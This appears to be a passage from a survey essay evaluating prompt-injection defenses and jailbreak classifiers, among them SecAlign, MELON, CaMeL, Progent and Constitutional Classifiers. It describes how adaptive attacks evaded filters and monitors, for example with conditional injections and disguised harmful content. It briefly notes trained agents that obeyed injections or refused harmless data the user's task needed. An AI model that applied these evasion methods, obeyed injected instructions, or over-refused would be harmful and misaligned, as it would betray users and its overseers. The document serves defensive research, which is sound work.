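Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, had already found problems with StruQ and with SecAlign, the predecessor of Meta SecAlign. The designers had measured success mainly with one injected instruction, which told the model to print a fixed phrase. Against GCG they reported a success rate of 4% for StruQ and 0% for SecAlign. Jia and colleagues injected many different tasks instead, taken from seven kinds of language exercise and from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They scored how well the model performed the attacker's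 task, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Attack | StruQ, exercises | StruQ, exam | SecAlign, exercises | SecAlign, exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Handwritten, adapted | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| GCG | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| GCG, adapted | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.88 |

Both defenses delete their reserved tokens from incoming data so that an attacker can't forge them. The adapted attacks instead used the ordinary tokens that the model represents most similarly to the reserved ones. This substitution helped GCG but slightly weakened the handwritten attack on SecAlign, perhaps because it roughly doubled the attack's length. The GCG figures come from only 50 exercise cases and 25 exam cases, but they are still hard to reconcile with the designers' figures of 4% and 0%. Most of the difference came from varying the attacker's task, before any adaptation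 to the defense.

They also found that the defended models were worse at ordinary tasks. On the exercises, the original Llama 3 8B scored 0.65, the StruQ version 0.54 and the SecAlign version 0.48. The designers had compared their models with a much older OpenAI model, which the defended and undefended versions both beat by similar margins.

Nasr's group compare these failures to those of image classifiers trained on stored or weak attacks instead of fresh, strong ones. SecAlign's designers had suggested extending their method by generating optimized injections at every training step.

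This may be necessary, but results on R2D2, one of Andriushchenko's targets, suggest that it isn't sufficient. R2D2's developers had trained it against GCG. Earlier attacks had succeeded against it 61% of the time, on a different set of requests. Andriushchenko and colleagues reached 100% by first showing the model an example of the unwanted behavior, to which it was especially sensitive. Nasr's group acknowledge that a search during training protects only against the kinds of attack it covers.

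### Filters

A filter is a separate model that reads incoming text or the main model's answer and blocks whatever it classifies as an attack. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models fine-tuned on examples of harmless text and known attacks. Model Armor is a proprietary Google product. Nasr and colleagues gave their search program each filter's confidence score and the main model's response so that it could learn to fool both models, much as Carlini and Wagner had done with image detectors.

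Many of the texts that got through looked like an ordinary note from a colleague or a company rule about record-keeping. Whether such a note is an attack depends on who wrote it and what the user wants, and a filter that checks only the text can't determine either. A stricter filter would also block genuine notes.

Zhan and colleagues had tested eight defenses earlier in 2025, including a Protect AI filter. They used 100 cases from InjecAgent, their own benchmark for agents that use tools, and two small open models, Vicuna 7B and Llama 3 8B. Attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defense. The filter caught 61% of the original injections but only 1% of the adapted ones on Vicuna and 10% on Llama.

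Strings found by GCG usually look like gibberish, so a defender can flag text to which a language model assigns very low probability. In one of Zhan and colleagues' tests, this filter caught 65% of the GCG strings. They then adapted the attack by switching to a method that builds the string from left to right and favours tokens that fit what came before. The filter caught 1% of the new strings, and the success rate on Vicuna was 76%, compared with 24% for ordinary GCG strings.

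Plain injections succeeded against Zhan and colleagues' undefended Llama agent only 9% of the time, far less often than adapted attacks succeeded against the defended agent. The researchers had full access to both models and all the defenses, which a real attacker often won't have, and they did not test combinations of defenses.

The way researchers score filters can also make them look better than they are. One common measure, AUC, is the chance that a detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless text. Attention Tracker, which looks for signs that a model's attention has moved away from the user's instruction, had a perfect AUC of 1.00 in Jia's tests. Yet at the threshold it used in practice, which AUC does not take into account, it missed 69% of the injections in the exam questions. It missed between 96% and 100% when the attack was adapted to lower its score.

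Nasr's group tested PromptGuard 2, which interfered with very little ordinary work but blocked very few attacks. Jia and colleagues found that the original PromptGuard caught every injection but also flagged 89% of the harmless exercises.

### Defenses that rely on a secret

Data Sentinel gives a separate detector model a secret word and asks it to repeat the word while ignoring the incoming text. If the detector fails to repeat the word, the text has probably hijacked it, so the system flags the text. The designers trained the detector against adaptive attackers and reported that it caught almost every attack, including those generated by GCG.

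To get past the detector, the attacker needs a text that changes what the main model does but not the detector's answer. Nasr and colleagues asked the main model to judge whether a message was positive or negative, and trained their attacker to make it judge whether the message was spam instead. The successful text redefined the task without changing the detector's answer. The main model then classified messages as spam or not with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model.

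At the start of this attack, the defended system refused every attempt. Partway through, the attacker found a few texts that partly worked and quickly improved them until they bypassed the defense every time. Anyone who stopped the run early would have seen a score near zero and might have called the defense robust.

MELON runs the assistant twice, first with the user's request and then with a harmless request to summarize the content that the assistant's tools returned. Summarizing doesn't require sending an email, so if the assistant tries to send the same email in both runs, the instruction must have come from the content, and MELON blocks the email.

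The search program succeeded against MELON 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 without any information about the defense, because by chance it found injections that worked only in the first run. When Nasr and colleagues gave it the paper and the code, it soon wrote conditional injections that the assistant followed during the real task and ignored while summarizing. This raised the rate to 95%.

Data Sentinel's secret word seems to be the kind of small, replaceable secret that Kerckhoffs's principle allows, but the attack didn't need to discover it. MELON's hidden request is a weaker secret, because changing its wording may not help against an injection that responds only to the user's real task.

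### Why the numbers do not rank the defenses

It would be a mistake to read the twelve results as a league table. Nasr and colleagues mostly followed each defense's original test, so the test sets and models differ, and they chose whichever attack seemed most promising for each defense. The seven defenses that they added to the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, are easier to compare:

| Defense | Static attack | Search attack | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
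|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

The medians leave out scenarios in which the search never succeeded. PIGuard resisted the search best, but the assistant completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. A filter that blocks much of everything will also block attacks, and Nasr's group doubt that the protection would remain if the filter were tuned to raise an acceptable number of false alarms. Their claim that all four filters substantially reduced usefulness is too sweeping, because PromptGuard reduced it by only two percentage points here.

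The choice of underlying model mattered at least as much as most of the defenses. The search attack had a 75% success rate against GPT-5 Mini with no defense, lower than its rate against Gemini with any defense except PIGuard. The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense, so a designer who used that attack to test a new defense on that model would have measured a 0% success rate even if the defense did nothing.

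Some of the defenses may have added real protection to GPT-5 Mini. The search succeeded 75% of the time against the undefended model, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defenses offer no improvement over an undefended model, which doesn't fit the Spotlighting result very well. They expect that a larger budget, such as several runs per scenario, would raise the success rate. That is plausible, since results varied a lot between runs, but they did not test it.

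### People against the search program

Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with the search program on 29 combinations of scenario, model and defense that both had attacked. The program succeeded on 69% of them within 800 queries. Each of the 29 was broken by at least one person, and people as a group also tended to need fewer attempts.

This is partly because up to 500 people worked on each combination, while the search ran once. Only three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The result is good evidence that the search misses attacks that people can find, but weaker evidence that a typical skilled person is better than the search at finding attacks.

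It still marks a change from image classifiers, where PGD easily beats any attack a person could devise by hand. Nasr's group recommend that designers spend some time attacking their own defense manually and make it easy for others to try. They think testing language models is more like ordinary computer security, where experts write attacks for a particular system.

The competition also shows how much an attack success rate depends on what is counted. Without a defense, 11.1% of the texts submitted against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, compared with 0.4% with MELON. But people still found 69 successful injections against MELON across the models in the competition. Spotlighting appeared to make things worse on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the share of submissions that succeeded rose from 28.8% to 43.7%. These rates don't cleanly measure a defense's effect, because people chose how often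 to submit and kept shortening texts that already worked.

### Objections and responses

A designer could reasonably object that the attackers had a lot of help. Someone who sends a malicious email to a stranger's assistant can't see the filter's confidence score or practise on the assistant 800 times. This objection applies less to the competition, where participants succeeded without knowing that a defense was present, although they could watch the assistant's reasoning. An attacker may also be able to practise on their own copy of the same product.

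*SecAlign* (2024) said its defense was not a standalone solution to prompt injection. It also claimed strong security against unseen attacks, including optimized ones, but Jia's results contradict that claim.

Some later designers have narrowed their claims. *RAISED* (2026) presents a new training defense and claims robustness only to static injections. Its designers also tried an adaptive attack program, but for most of the models and defenses the program never scored above zero, so it had nothing to learn from. They write that such a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness", and leave open whether the defense withstands adaptive attacks.

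In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) attacked his own detector, which compares incoming text with known attacks in the way that biologists align genetic sequences. It caught 19 of 20 attacks before he adapted them and none afterwards. In a second experiment, he adapted 20 attacks to a detector that looks for abrupt changes in writing style. That detector missed all 20, while his full set of detectors caught them all. He takes this as partial support for combining different methods, but he had not adapted the attacks to the other detectors. Nasr and colleagues report that their adaptive attacks still worked against several safeguards combined.

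Nasr's group still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, but their figures support this for only some of the filters. PIGuard stopped AgentDojo's static attack completely on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Protect AI halved its success, but PromptGuard and Model Armor let nearly all of it through. That attack is a single well-known template, so PromptGuard and Model Armor may do better against other crude attacks.

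*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a simpler kind of filter did hold up. It tested nine set-ups against an AI attacker that tried to make a model reveal secrets from its instructions, revising its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that depended on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This approach suits cases where the developer knows exactly what the model must not reveal. Such a check is much harder to write for an email that the user might have wanted to send.

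## Prompt-injection defenses built with adaptive attackers in mind

Developers have responded to these failures in two main ways. Some train the model on injections from an attack program that keeps looking for new strategies, much as adversarial training does for images. Others assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, so they limit what an agent can do, regardless of what it has read.

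### RETA: checking the action instead of the text

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, argue that earlier defenses failed because they judged whether incoming text looked like an attack, and the attacker writes that text. Their method, RETA, trains an agent to check its actions against the user's request, which the attacker can't change. Before each action, the agent reasons in writing about whether anything in the latest tool result tries to redirect it and whether its planned action follows from the user's request alone. For example, an agent asked to summarize an email should not follow an instruction in the email to make a bank transfer.

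To collect training data, they use reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack an undefended copy of the agent. This attacker earns a reward when an injection works and a further reward when the strategy is unfamiliar. Another model describes each strategy in words, such as pretending that the user's task is already finished. A program breaks these descriptions down into 32 recurring ingredients, and a judge model gives each new attack a score $s$ from 1 to 5 for how fully the known ingredients explain it. The further reward is

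$$r = 1 - \frac{s-1}{4}.$$

The extra reward ranges from 0 for a completely familiar strategy to 1 for a completely new one. The program rebuilds its list of ingredients every 50 training steps, so a new strategy soon stops earning the extra reward.

The agent then trains on the successful injections. It earns separate rewards for not carrying out the attacker's task, finishing the user's task, and reasoning properly about its actions. Without the reward for finishing the user's task, it could score well by refusing to do anything.

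He and colleagues trained on 560 cases involving shopping, software projects and daily life, and tested on AgentDojo. They used six attack programs that revise their injections based on the defended agent's responses. Three rewrite text, including the evolutionary search from Nasr's study, and three train an attacker by reinforcement learning. Because these attacks take a lot of computation, they ran each one on only 40 cases per model. Simple attacks had already succeeded in all of these cases against the undefended agent. The table gives the average success rate over the six attacks.

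| Defense | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Meta SecAlign | 12.5% | 5.0% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 3.75% |

Each average covers 240 runs. On Qwen3-4B, the attacks succeeded in 7 runs against RETA and 30 against Meta SecAlign, a clear difference. On Llama, the counts were 9 and 12, too close to rank the two defenses. The evolutionary search was the strongest attack on RETA, with success rates of 7.5% and 5%.

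Most of the improvement over training on fixed attacks came from the collected injections. The evolutionary search succeeded 50% of the time against the Qwen agent when it was trained only on fixed attacks, and 17.5% when it was trained on the collected injections. Adding the written reasoning and separate rewards lowered the rate to 7.5%. In some of the remaining failures, the agent wrote that an instruction was untrusted and then followed it. In others, it refused to use harmless data that the user's task required.

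### PIPETTE: when more attacks make worse training data

In *PIPETTE*, the same group (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) questioned an assumption behind this kind of training, that an attack program that breaks more tasks supplies better training data. They ran two published attack programs on the 560 training cases. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 69% of the cases and collected 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and collected 4,282.

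They trained agents on each collection, either by reinforcement learning or by imitation of recorded safe behavior. They then tried three unfamiliar attacks on 40 AgentDojo cases. The table shows how many cases the most successful attack broke. The last column is for injections from PIPETTE, their own system, which rewards new strategies much as RETA does.

| Agent and training method | RL-Hammer's injections | PISmith's injections | PIPETTE's injections |
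|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker defense in three of the four setups. But two of those differences were only one or two cases, and on Llama the collections were nearly the same size (1,783 and 1,671 injections). Even the gap between 19 and 11 could partly be chance, because with 40 cases each rate has a standard error of seven or eight percentage points. Simple attacks had already broken all 40 cases on an unprotected Qwen3-4B, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, so the rates come from a stress test on known weak spots and don't estimate how often attacks succeed in ordinary use.

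This is reasonable evidence that the number of successful injections poorly predicts their value for training. A large collection isn't necessarily harmful, since PIPETTE's was the largest, with 8,299 injections for Qwen3-4B, and produced the strongest agents.

He and colleagues think the difference is variety. An attack program that has found one working trick can keep earning rewards by reusing it. PISmith and RL-Hammer both try to encourage variety, but they measure it by wording. RL-Hammer's designers reported that their attacker met the requirement by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. He's group used a language model to score, from 0 to 1, how well the strategies in each collection explained injections from an attack that none of the programs had seen. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 and PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. The group has not checked the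 scoring model's ratings against human judgment and doesn't claim that a lack of variety is the only cause of the difference.

PIPETTE changes the agent's training too. Under RETA's rule, an action had to follow from the user's request alone, whereas PIPETTE lets outside content supply details, such as an address, but not a new goal. It also gives feedback on each token $y_j$ that the agent writes:

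$$r(y_j) = \log \frac{\pi(y_j \mid H, z^+, y_{<j})}{\pi(y_j \mid H, z^-, y_{<j})}.$$

$H$ is everything the agent has read, including the injection, and $y_{<j}$ is what it has written so far in this step. The developer knows where the injection is during training, so $z^+$ can be a hint that quotes it and tells the agent to ignore it, and $z^-$ a matching hint that tells the agent to obey it. If a token has probability 0.6 with the first hint and 0.2 with the second, the reward is $\log 3$, or about 1.1, and training makes that token more likely. A single score for the whole task can't provide this feedback, because an agent that obeyed the attacker and one that gave up both score zero. The Qwen3-4B agent completed 65.0% of ordinary tasks when trained with this feedback, compared with 60.8% when trained without it and 61.9% for the undefended model.

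He and colleagues tested the complete system on three models with two search attacks. The evolutionary search was again the stronger:

| Model | No added defense | Other trained defense | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta SecAlign) | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70% | 30% (SecOPD) | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | not tested | 10% |

### How adaptive the training and the tests were

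Unlike Mądry's adversarial training, which makes new attacks at every step, RETA and PIPETTE collect all their injections from the original, undefended agent and then train on them, so they are closer to training on a large and varied stored set. He and colleagues acknowledge that a single pass can't reveal weaknesses that appear only in the hardened agent, but suspect that an attacker starting afresh against that agent might succeed too rarely to learn anything.

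The attacks in the PIPETTE tests were fairly weak. A model with 4 billion parameters wrote the injections, whereas Nasr's group had used Gemini 2.5 Pro. The search programs could observe the agent's behavior for about 250 attempts per case. However, their instructions contained nothing specific to PIPETTE, even though the stated threat model assumes an attacker who knows how the defense works. This could matter a lot, since Nasr's search program broke MELON more often once it had MELON's design. An attacker who had read about PIPETTE might write injections that present the malicious action as part of the user's request.

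Small differences in usefulness between these papers also mean little, because the papers report different scores for the same model on the same 97 ordinary tasks. The RETA paper reports 48.5% for undefended Llama, and the PIPETTE paper reports 40.2%. For Meta SecAlign on Llama, the figures are 46.4% and 29.9%.

### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a system meant to stay secure even if an injection completely compromises the model that processes it.

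Suppose a user tells an email assistant, "Find the email about the budget meeting and send our budget file to the address it gives." An attacker wrote that email. It gives the attacker's own address and also tells the assistant to forward all password-reset messages. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. A planning model reads the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts an address, opens the budget file and sends it.
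2. A separate model reads the email and returns the address. This model can't use any tools, so the instruction to forward other messages has no effect, even if the model accepts it.
3. The interpreter that runs the program labels every value with its source and with who may read it. The address carries a label saying that it came from an outsider's email, and the file carries a list of permitted readers.
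4. Before the program sends anything, ordinary code compares these labels with a written policy. The attacker's address isn't on the file's list of readers, so CaMeL blocks the email or asks the user to approve it.

The fixed plan stops the extra forwarding, but it doesn't stop the file from going to the wrong address, because sending the file was part of the plan. The labels and the policy are needed to stop the file from going to the wrong address.

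CaMeL's guarantee holds only if the user's request is trustworthy, the initial labels are right, and the interpreter works correctly. Then untrusted text can't add a new action to the program, and no tool receives data that the policy forbids it. This is true however the attacker words the injection, so searching longer for better wording doesn't help. The text can still influence choices that the plan leaves open. For example, if the user says "if this is a meeting request, add it to my calendar", the email determines whether the assistant adds anything.

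The guarantee doesn't cover whether the content is true. An email with invented sales figures can produce a false summary, which the assistant can then send to the intended recipient. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, note that CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude this kind of harm. CaMeL's protection also depends on a well-written policy. If the policy let any file go to any address found in the inbox, CaMeL, working as designed, would send the budget file to the attacker.

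Asking users for approval may not help much if requests come so often that people stop reading them. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, even if the user has pasted an attacker's text into it. Debenedetti and colleagues themselves demonstrated two side channels, which leak information indirectly. In one, the attacker triggers an error, and whether the program stops can reveal something about private data.

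CaMeL also makes the agent less useful. Narisetty and colleagues cite results with OpenAI's o3 model, in which the agent completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it, and CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens. The PIPETTE tests by He and colleagues included CaMeL on two small models. On Qwen3-4B, it lowered completion of ordinary tasks from 61.9% to 57.7%, and completion under static attack from 44.5% to 37.1%. On Llama, it made almost no difference to ordinary tasks.

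The static attacks succeeded 1.7% of the time against CaMeL on Qwen3-4B and 0.5% against PIPETTE. CaMeL's nonzero rate doesn't by itself contradict its guarantee, because some of the attacker's tasks may need only actions that the plan and the policy allow. PIPETTE's lower rate doesn't show that it is safer, because that rate covers only five fixed attacks, while CaMeL's guarantee also covers injections that nobody has written yet.

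### Progent's rules and a first outside test

Progent, which Shi and colleagues proposed in 2025, checks each tool call against a list of rules. A rule names a tool and can restrict what the agent passes to it. If a user asks an agent to pay an electricity bill, the rules might let the agent read the bill and transfer up to $100 to the electricity company, but forbid every other transfer. Ordinary code enforces the rules and can sit between an existing agent and its tools, so developers don't have to rebuild the agent as they do for CaMeL.

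Progent doesn't track where a value came from. If a rule allows transfers to any saved contact, an attacker can still use an injection to choose the contact. A language model also writes the rules for each request and can widen them as the agent reads more, so an attacker can try to manipulate that model. According to Narisetty and colleagues, Progent's designers reported that it cut the success rate of AgentDojo's static attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. When the designers attacked the rule-writing model itself, success rates stayed between about 0.5% and 4.2%.

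Narisetty and colleagues call CaMeL, Progent and similar systems "out-of-band" defenses because they enforce security outside the model. They compare prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. The solution to SQL injection was to separate commands from data rather than to get better at detecting malicious commands. The comparison is a good argument for the general approach, but it can't prove that a particular system has no vulnerabilities.

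Their main complaint is that researchers have mostly tested these systems on static attacks, which also made the twelve earlier defenses look strong. In their abstract, they overstate this by applying it to every such system, though they also describe adaptive tests by Progent's designers. The narrower claim is that nobody has run a standard, independent set of adaptive tests across these defenses.

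They propose a protocol to fill this gap. The attacker knows the policy and tries several approaches:

- searching for text that gets a harmful action past the deployed checks;
- faking the source of a piece of data;
- persuading the user to approve a harmful action;
- looking for side channels.

The evaluator records successful attacks, completed tasks, approval requests and extra computation.

In a limited first run, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the rule writer. They took eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings and repeated the experiment three times. They tried one adaptive attack, which described the malicious action as a necessary step that someone had already authorized, so that the rule writer would permit it.

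| Setting | No defense | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one, which suggests that it was weak. An attacker who knows the defense can always use the standard attack instead, and choosing the better attack in each setting would have averaged 4.8%. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the polite wording aimed at the rule writer also made the agent less likely to obey. The three repetitions gave very similar results, so the measurements are repeatable, but a better attack might still succeed. The workspace results don't show whether Progent works, because the agent ignored those injections even without it.

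The drawbacks were much clearer. Progent cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the system made about 15 times as many model calls per task. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools of this kind, and describe the study as preliminary and not peer-reviewed. They name an attack that uses only permitted actions as the next test. That seems the right choice, since a check that blocks forbidden actions is not designed to stop such an attack.

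### Blocking known secrets

Ordinary code also did well in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, which tested nine setups. The model's instructions contained three secrets, including an access token, and a code filter blocked any answer that repeated text from those instructions. The filter let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Five other defenses, each tested alone, broke after 39 to 277 rounds of ten attacks each.

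This task is much narrower than stopping prompt injection in general, because the attacker is the user, the model takes no actions, and the developer knows exactly which text to block. For secrets, the result is good evidence that the filter stops word-for-word leaks but weak evidence that it keeps a secret safe. The scoring program looked for the exact text of each secret, much as the filter did, so an answer that spelled the token backwards could pass the filter and count as no leak. The attack program used the same scores to select which attacks to develop, and those scores did not reward encoded answers.

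The claim that only output filtering held also needs qualifying, because a setup that combined all the defenses held too, though it included the filter. Without the filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks on that combination leaked something. The worst of these scored 0.10, and leaking a single secret scored 0.30, so the leaks were fragments of the instructions or the assistant's name. The reported total of 15,000 attacks is unclear, because the paper describes six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would make 30,000.

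### Pop-ups that hide where they lead

A web agent reads and clicks on pages for the user, so an attacker can target it through what a page displays. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses 360 test pages, each showing a pop-up over a screenshot from one of ten real websites. The pop-ups look ordinary and prompt the agent to sign in again, prove that it is human, or allow notifications. Each pop-up has a button that leads to an attacker's login page, permission page or file download. The button's address is in the page's code but not in the screenshot, so a defense that uses only the screenshot can't determine where the button leads.

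The adaptive attacker knows how the defense works but has no access to its weights. A language model rewrites the pop-up and changes its appearance for up to ten rounds, using the defense's responses as feedback. Zhang and colleagues record separately whether the agent reaches the attacker's page, interacts with it, and completes the harmful action. By the last and strictest measure, the attack succeeded on average 91.87% of the time across ten defense setups for agents that see only screenshots, and 91.99% of the time across eleven setups for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. Successful pages often worked on other agents without changes.

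The login test counts an attack as successful if the agent types any text into the attacker's page, even if that text isn't a real password. The averages may also hide differences between individual defenses. Still, one of the defenses checks whether each proposed action fits the user's task, an idea close to RETA's. That check is hard to apply here because signing in can be part of the user's task, and the danger is in where the button leads.

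CaMeL's approach is also hard to apply, because a web agent often can't plan its clicks before seeing the page. A Progent-style rule could instead let the agent enter passwords or download files only on sites the user has approved. Enforcing the rule would require reading the button's real destination from the page's code, but not judging whether the pop-up looked legitimate.

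## Safeguards in deployed products, where the defender can respond

A published defense stays the same while researchers re-test it, but a company running a product can respond to an attack. It can watch for suspicious traffic, close the attacker's account and change the safeguard. These measures don't make a weak filter stronger in a laboratory test, but they may make it harder for attackers to find attacks that work and shorten how long those attacks keep working.

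### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic built Constitutional Classifiers to stop people from using its Claude models to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The main aim is to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get detailed answers to nearly every question in a forbidden field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters, one that checks the user's message and one that checks Claude's answer as Claude writes it.

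The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes questions and answers for each category. Other programs translate and reword them, put some into known jailbreak formats, and invent new jailbreaks. Both classifiers train on the results and a large amount of harmless text.

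The output classifier has to judge an answer before it is complete. For an answer with tokens $t_1,\dots,t_T$, training minimizes

$$\lambda\, L_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} L_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})\big).$$

The first term, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the classifier good at predicting ordinary text. The second term penalizes the gap, at every token, between the classifier's current estimate and the label $y$, which is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. In use, the system stops the answer as soon as the estimate passes a threshold and can't reverse that decision, so training gradually shifts from scoring each estimate separately to scoring the highest estimate so far.

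These classifiers have an easier task than the prompt-injection filters that failed in Nasr's study, because instructions for making a nerve agent are harmful whoever asks for them, while a malicious email can look exactly like an ordinary one. The attacker has to hide the subject from the classifiers and still get a usable answer from Claude.

### The private bounty and the public challenge

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it, and 183 actively took part. They offered up to $15,000 for a method that got answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if its score for detail was at least half that of an unguarded model's answer. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. None of the reported methods got answers to all ten questions.

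In one report, an attack had seemed to succeed because a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues didn't blame the classifier for this, which is fair when judging the method, but a real attacker would still have received the information.

The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a product. The team then trained a more practical version, using smaller models and many more examples of harmless content. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), automatically generated jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time with these classifiers. The new version refused an extra 19 of 5,000 sampled ordinary conversations (0.38%), an increase that was not statistically significant. The increase in refusals was more noticeable on chemistry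 questions. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get past its safeguards on eight questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody succeeded on all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

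Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged during the challenge. In ordinary use, it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and update the classifiers once someone found a weakness. Participants also had an automatic grader to check their answers, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, was disappointed that the private bounty counted only universal jailbreaks, because a method that works on some of the questions also reveals a gap. The results partly support his view. Nine of the private reports answered more than six of the ten questions at the half-detail standard. When Sharma's team required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five. They think many of the high-scoring answers were less useful than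 their scores suggest, because participants had learned to raise their scores with long, rambling text.

### A newer version, and an outside attack

In further testing, Anthropic found that attackers could split up or disguise harmful content so that neither the question nor the answer looked harmful by itself. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the two filters with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the question.

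They also measured how such disguises affect the model's answers. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a difficult science exam, but 49% under one of these attacks and 32.3% under another. An attacker who gets past the filter this way may therefore get worse answers, though the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a less damaging one.

Checking every exchange with a larger classifier took a lot of compute, so the final system has two stages. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the values inside Claude's network, checks all traffic with almost no added compute. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores. In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that answers more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

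| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Cost relative to first row | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Overhead clearly fell, and Anthropic puts the final system's total at roughly 1%, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the first system's rate, testers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, and about 12% of the time they would have found one or none by chance. The three newer systems together had 8 in 993,000 queries, which is better evidence of an improvement, but the questions and payments also changed between tests.

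Anthropic also reports that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% figure comes from the 2025 paper. Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.073% for their own version of the older design, and the drop from that figure is about a third.

In 1,736 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Nobody in the bounty program had found one for the two-classifier system either, but expert testers outside it did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A bounty that turns up no universal jailbreak is therefore limited evidence that none exists.

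The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has since automated the search for jailbreaks. Its *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes a program that found universal jailbreaks for both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input filter on OpenAI's GPT-5, using only feedback on whether each message was blocked. The attack on Anthropic's system took 660,000 queries and cost about $330. Before the attack, Claude's answers to unseen questions about biological misuse contained none of the technical details on the institute's marking list. Afterward they contained 25.5%, or 68% with better prompting.

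The institute ran the attack on accounts that were exempt from bans. It thinks repeated flags would probably have led OpenAI to close a standard account. The attack also took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with help. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (ICML 2026 version) concludes that defenders should look for patterns across many messages as well as judging each one, because the search triggers so many flags. Both companies have added measures against this attack.

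### Gemini and attacks that keep changing

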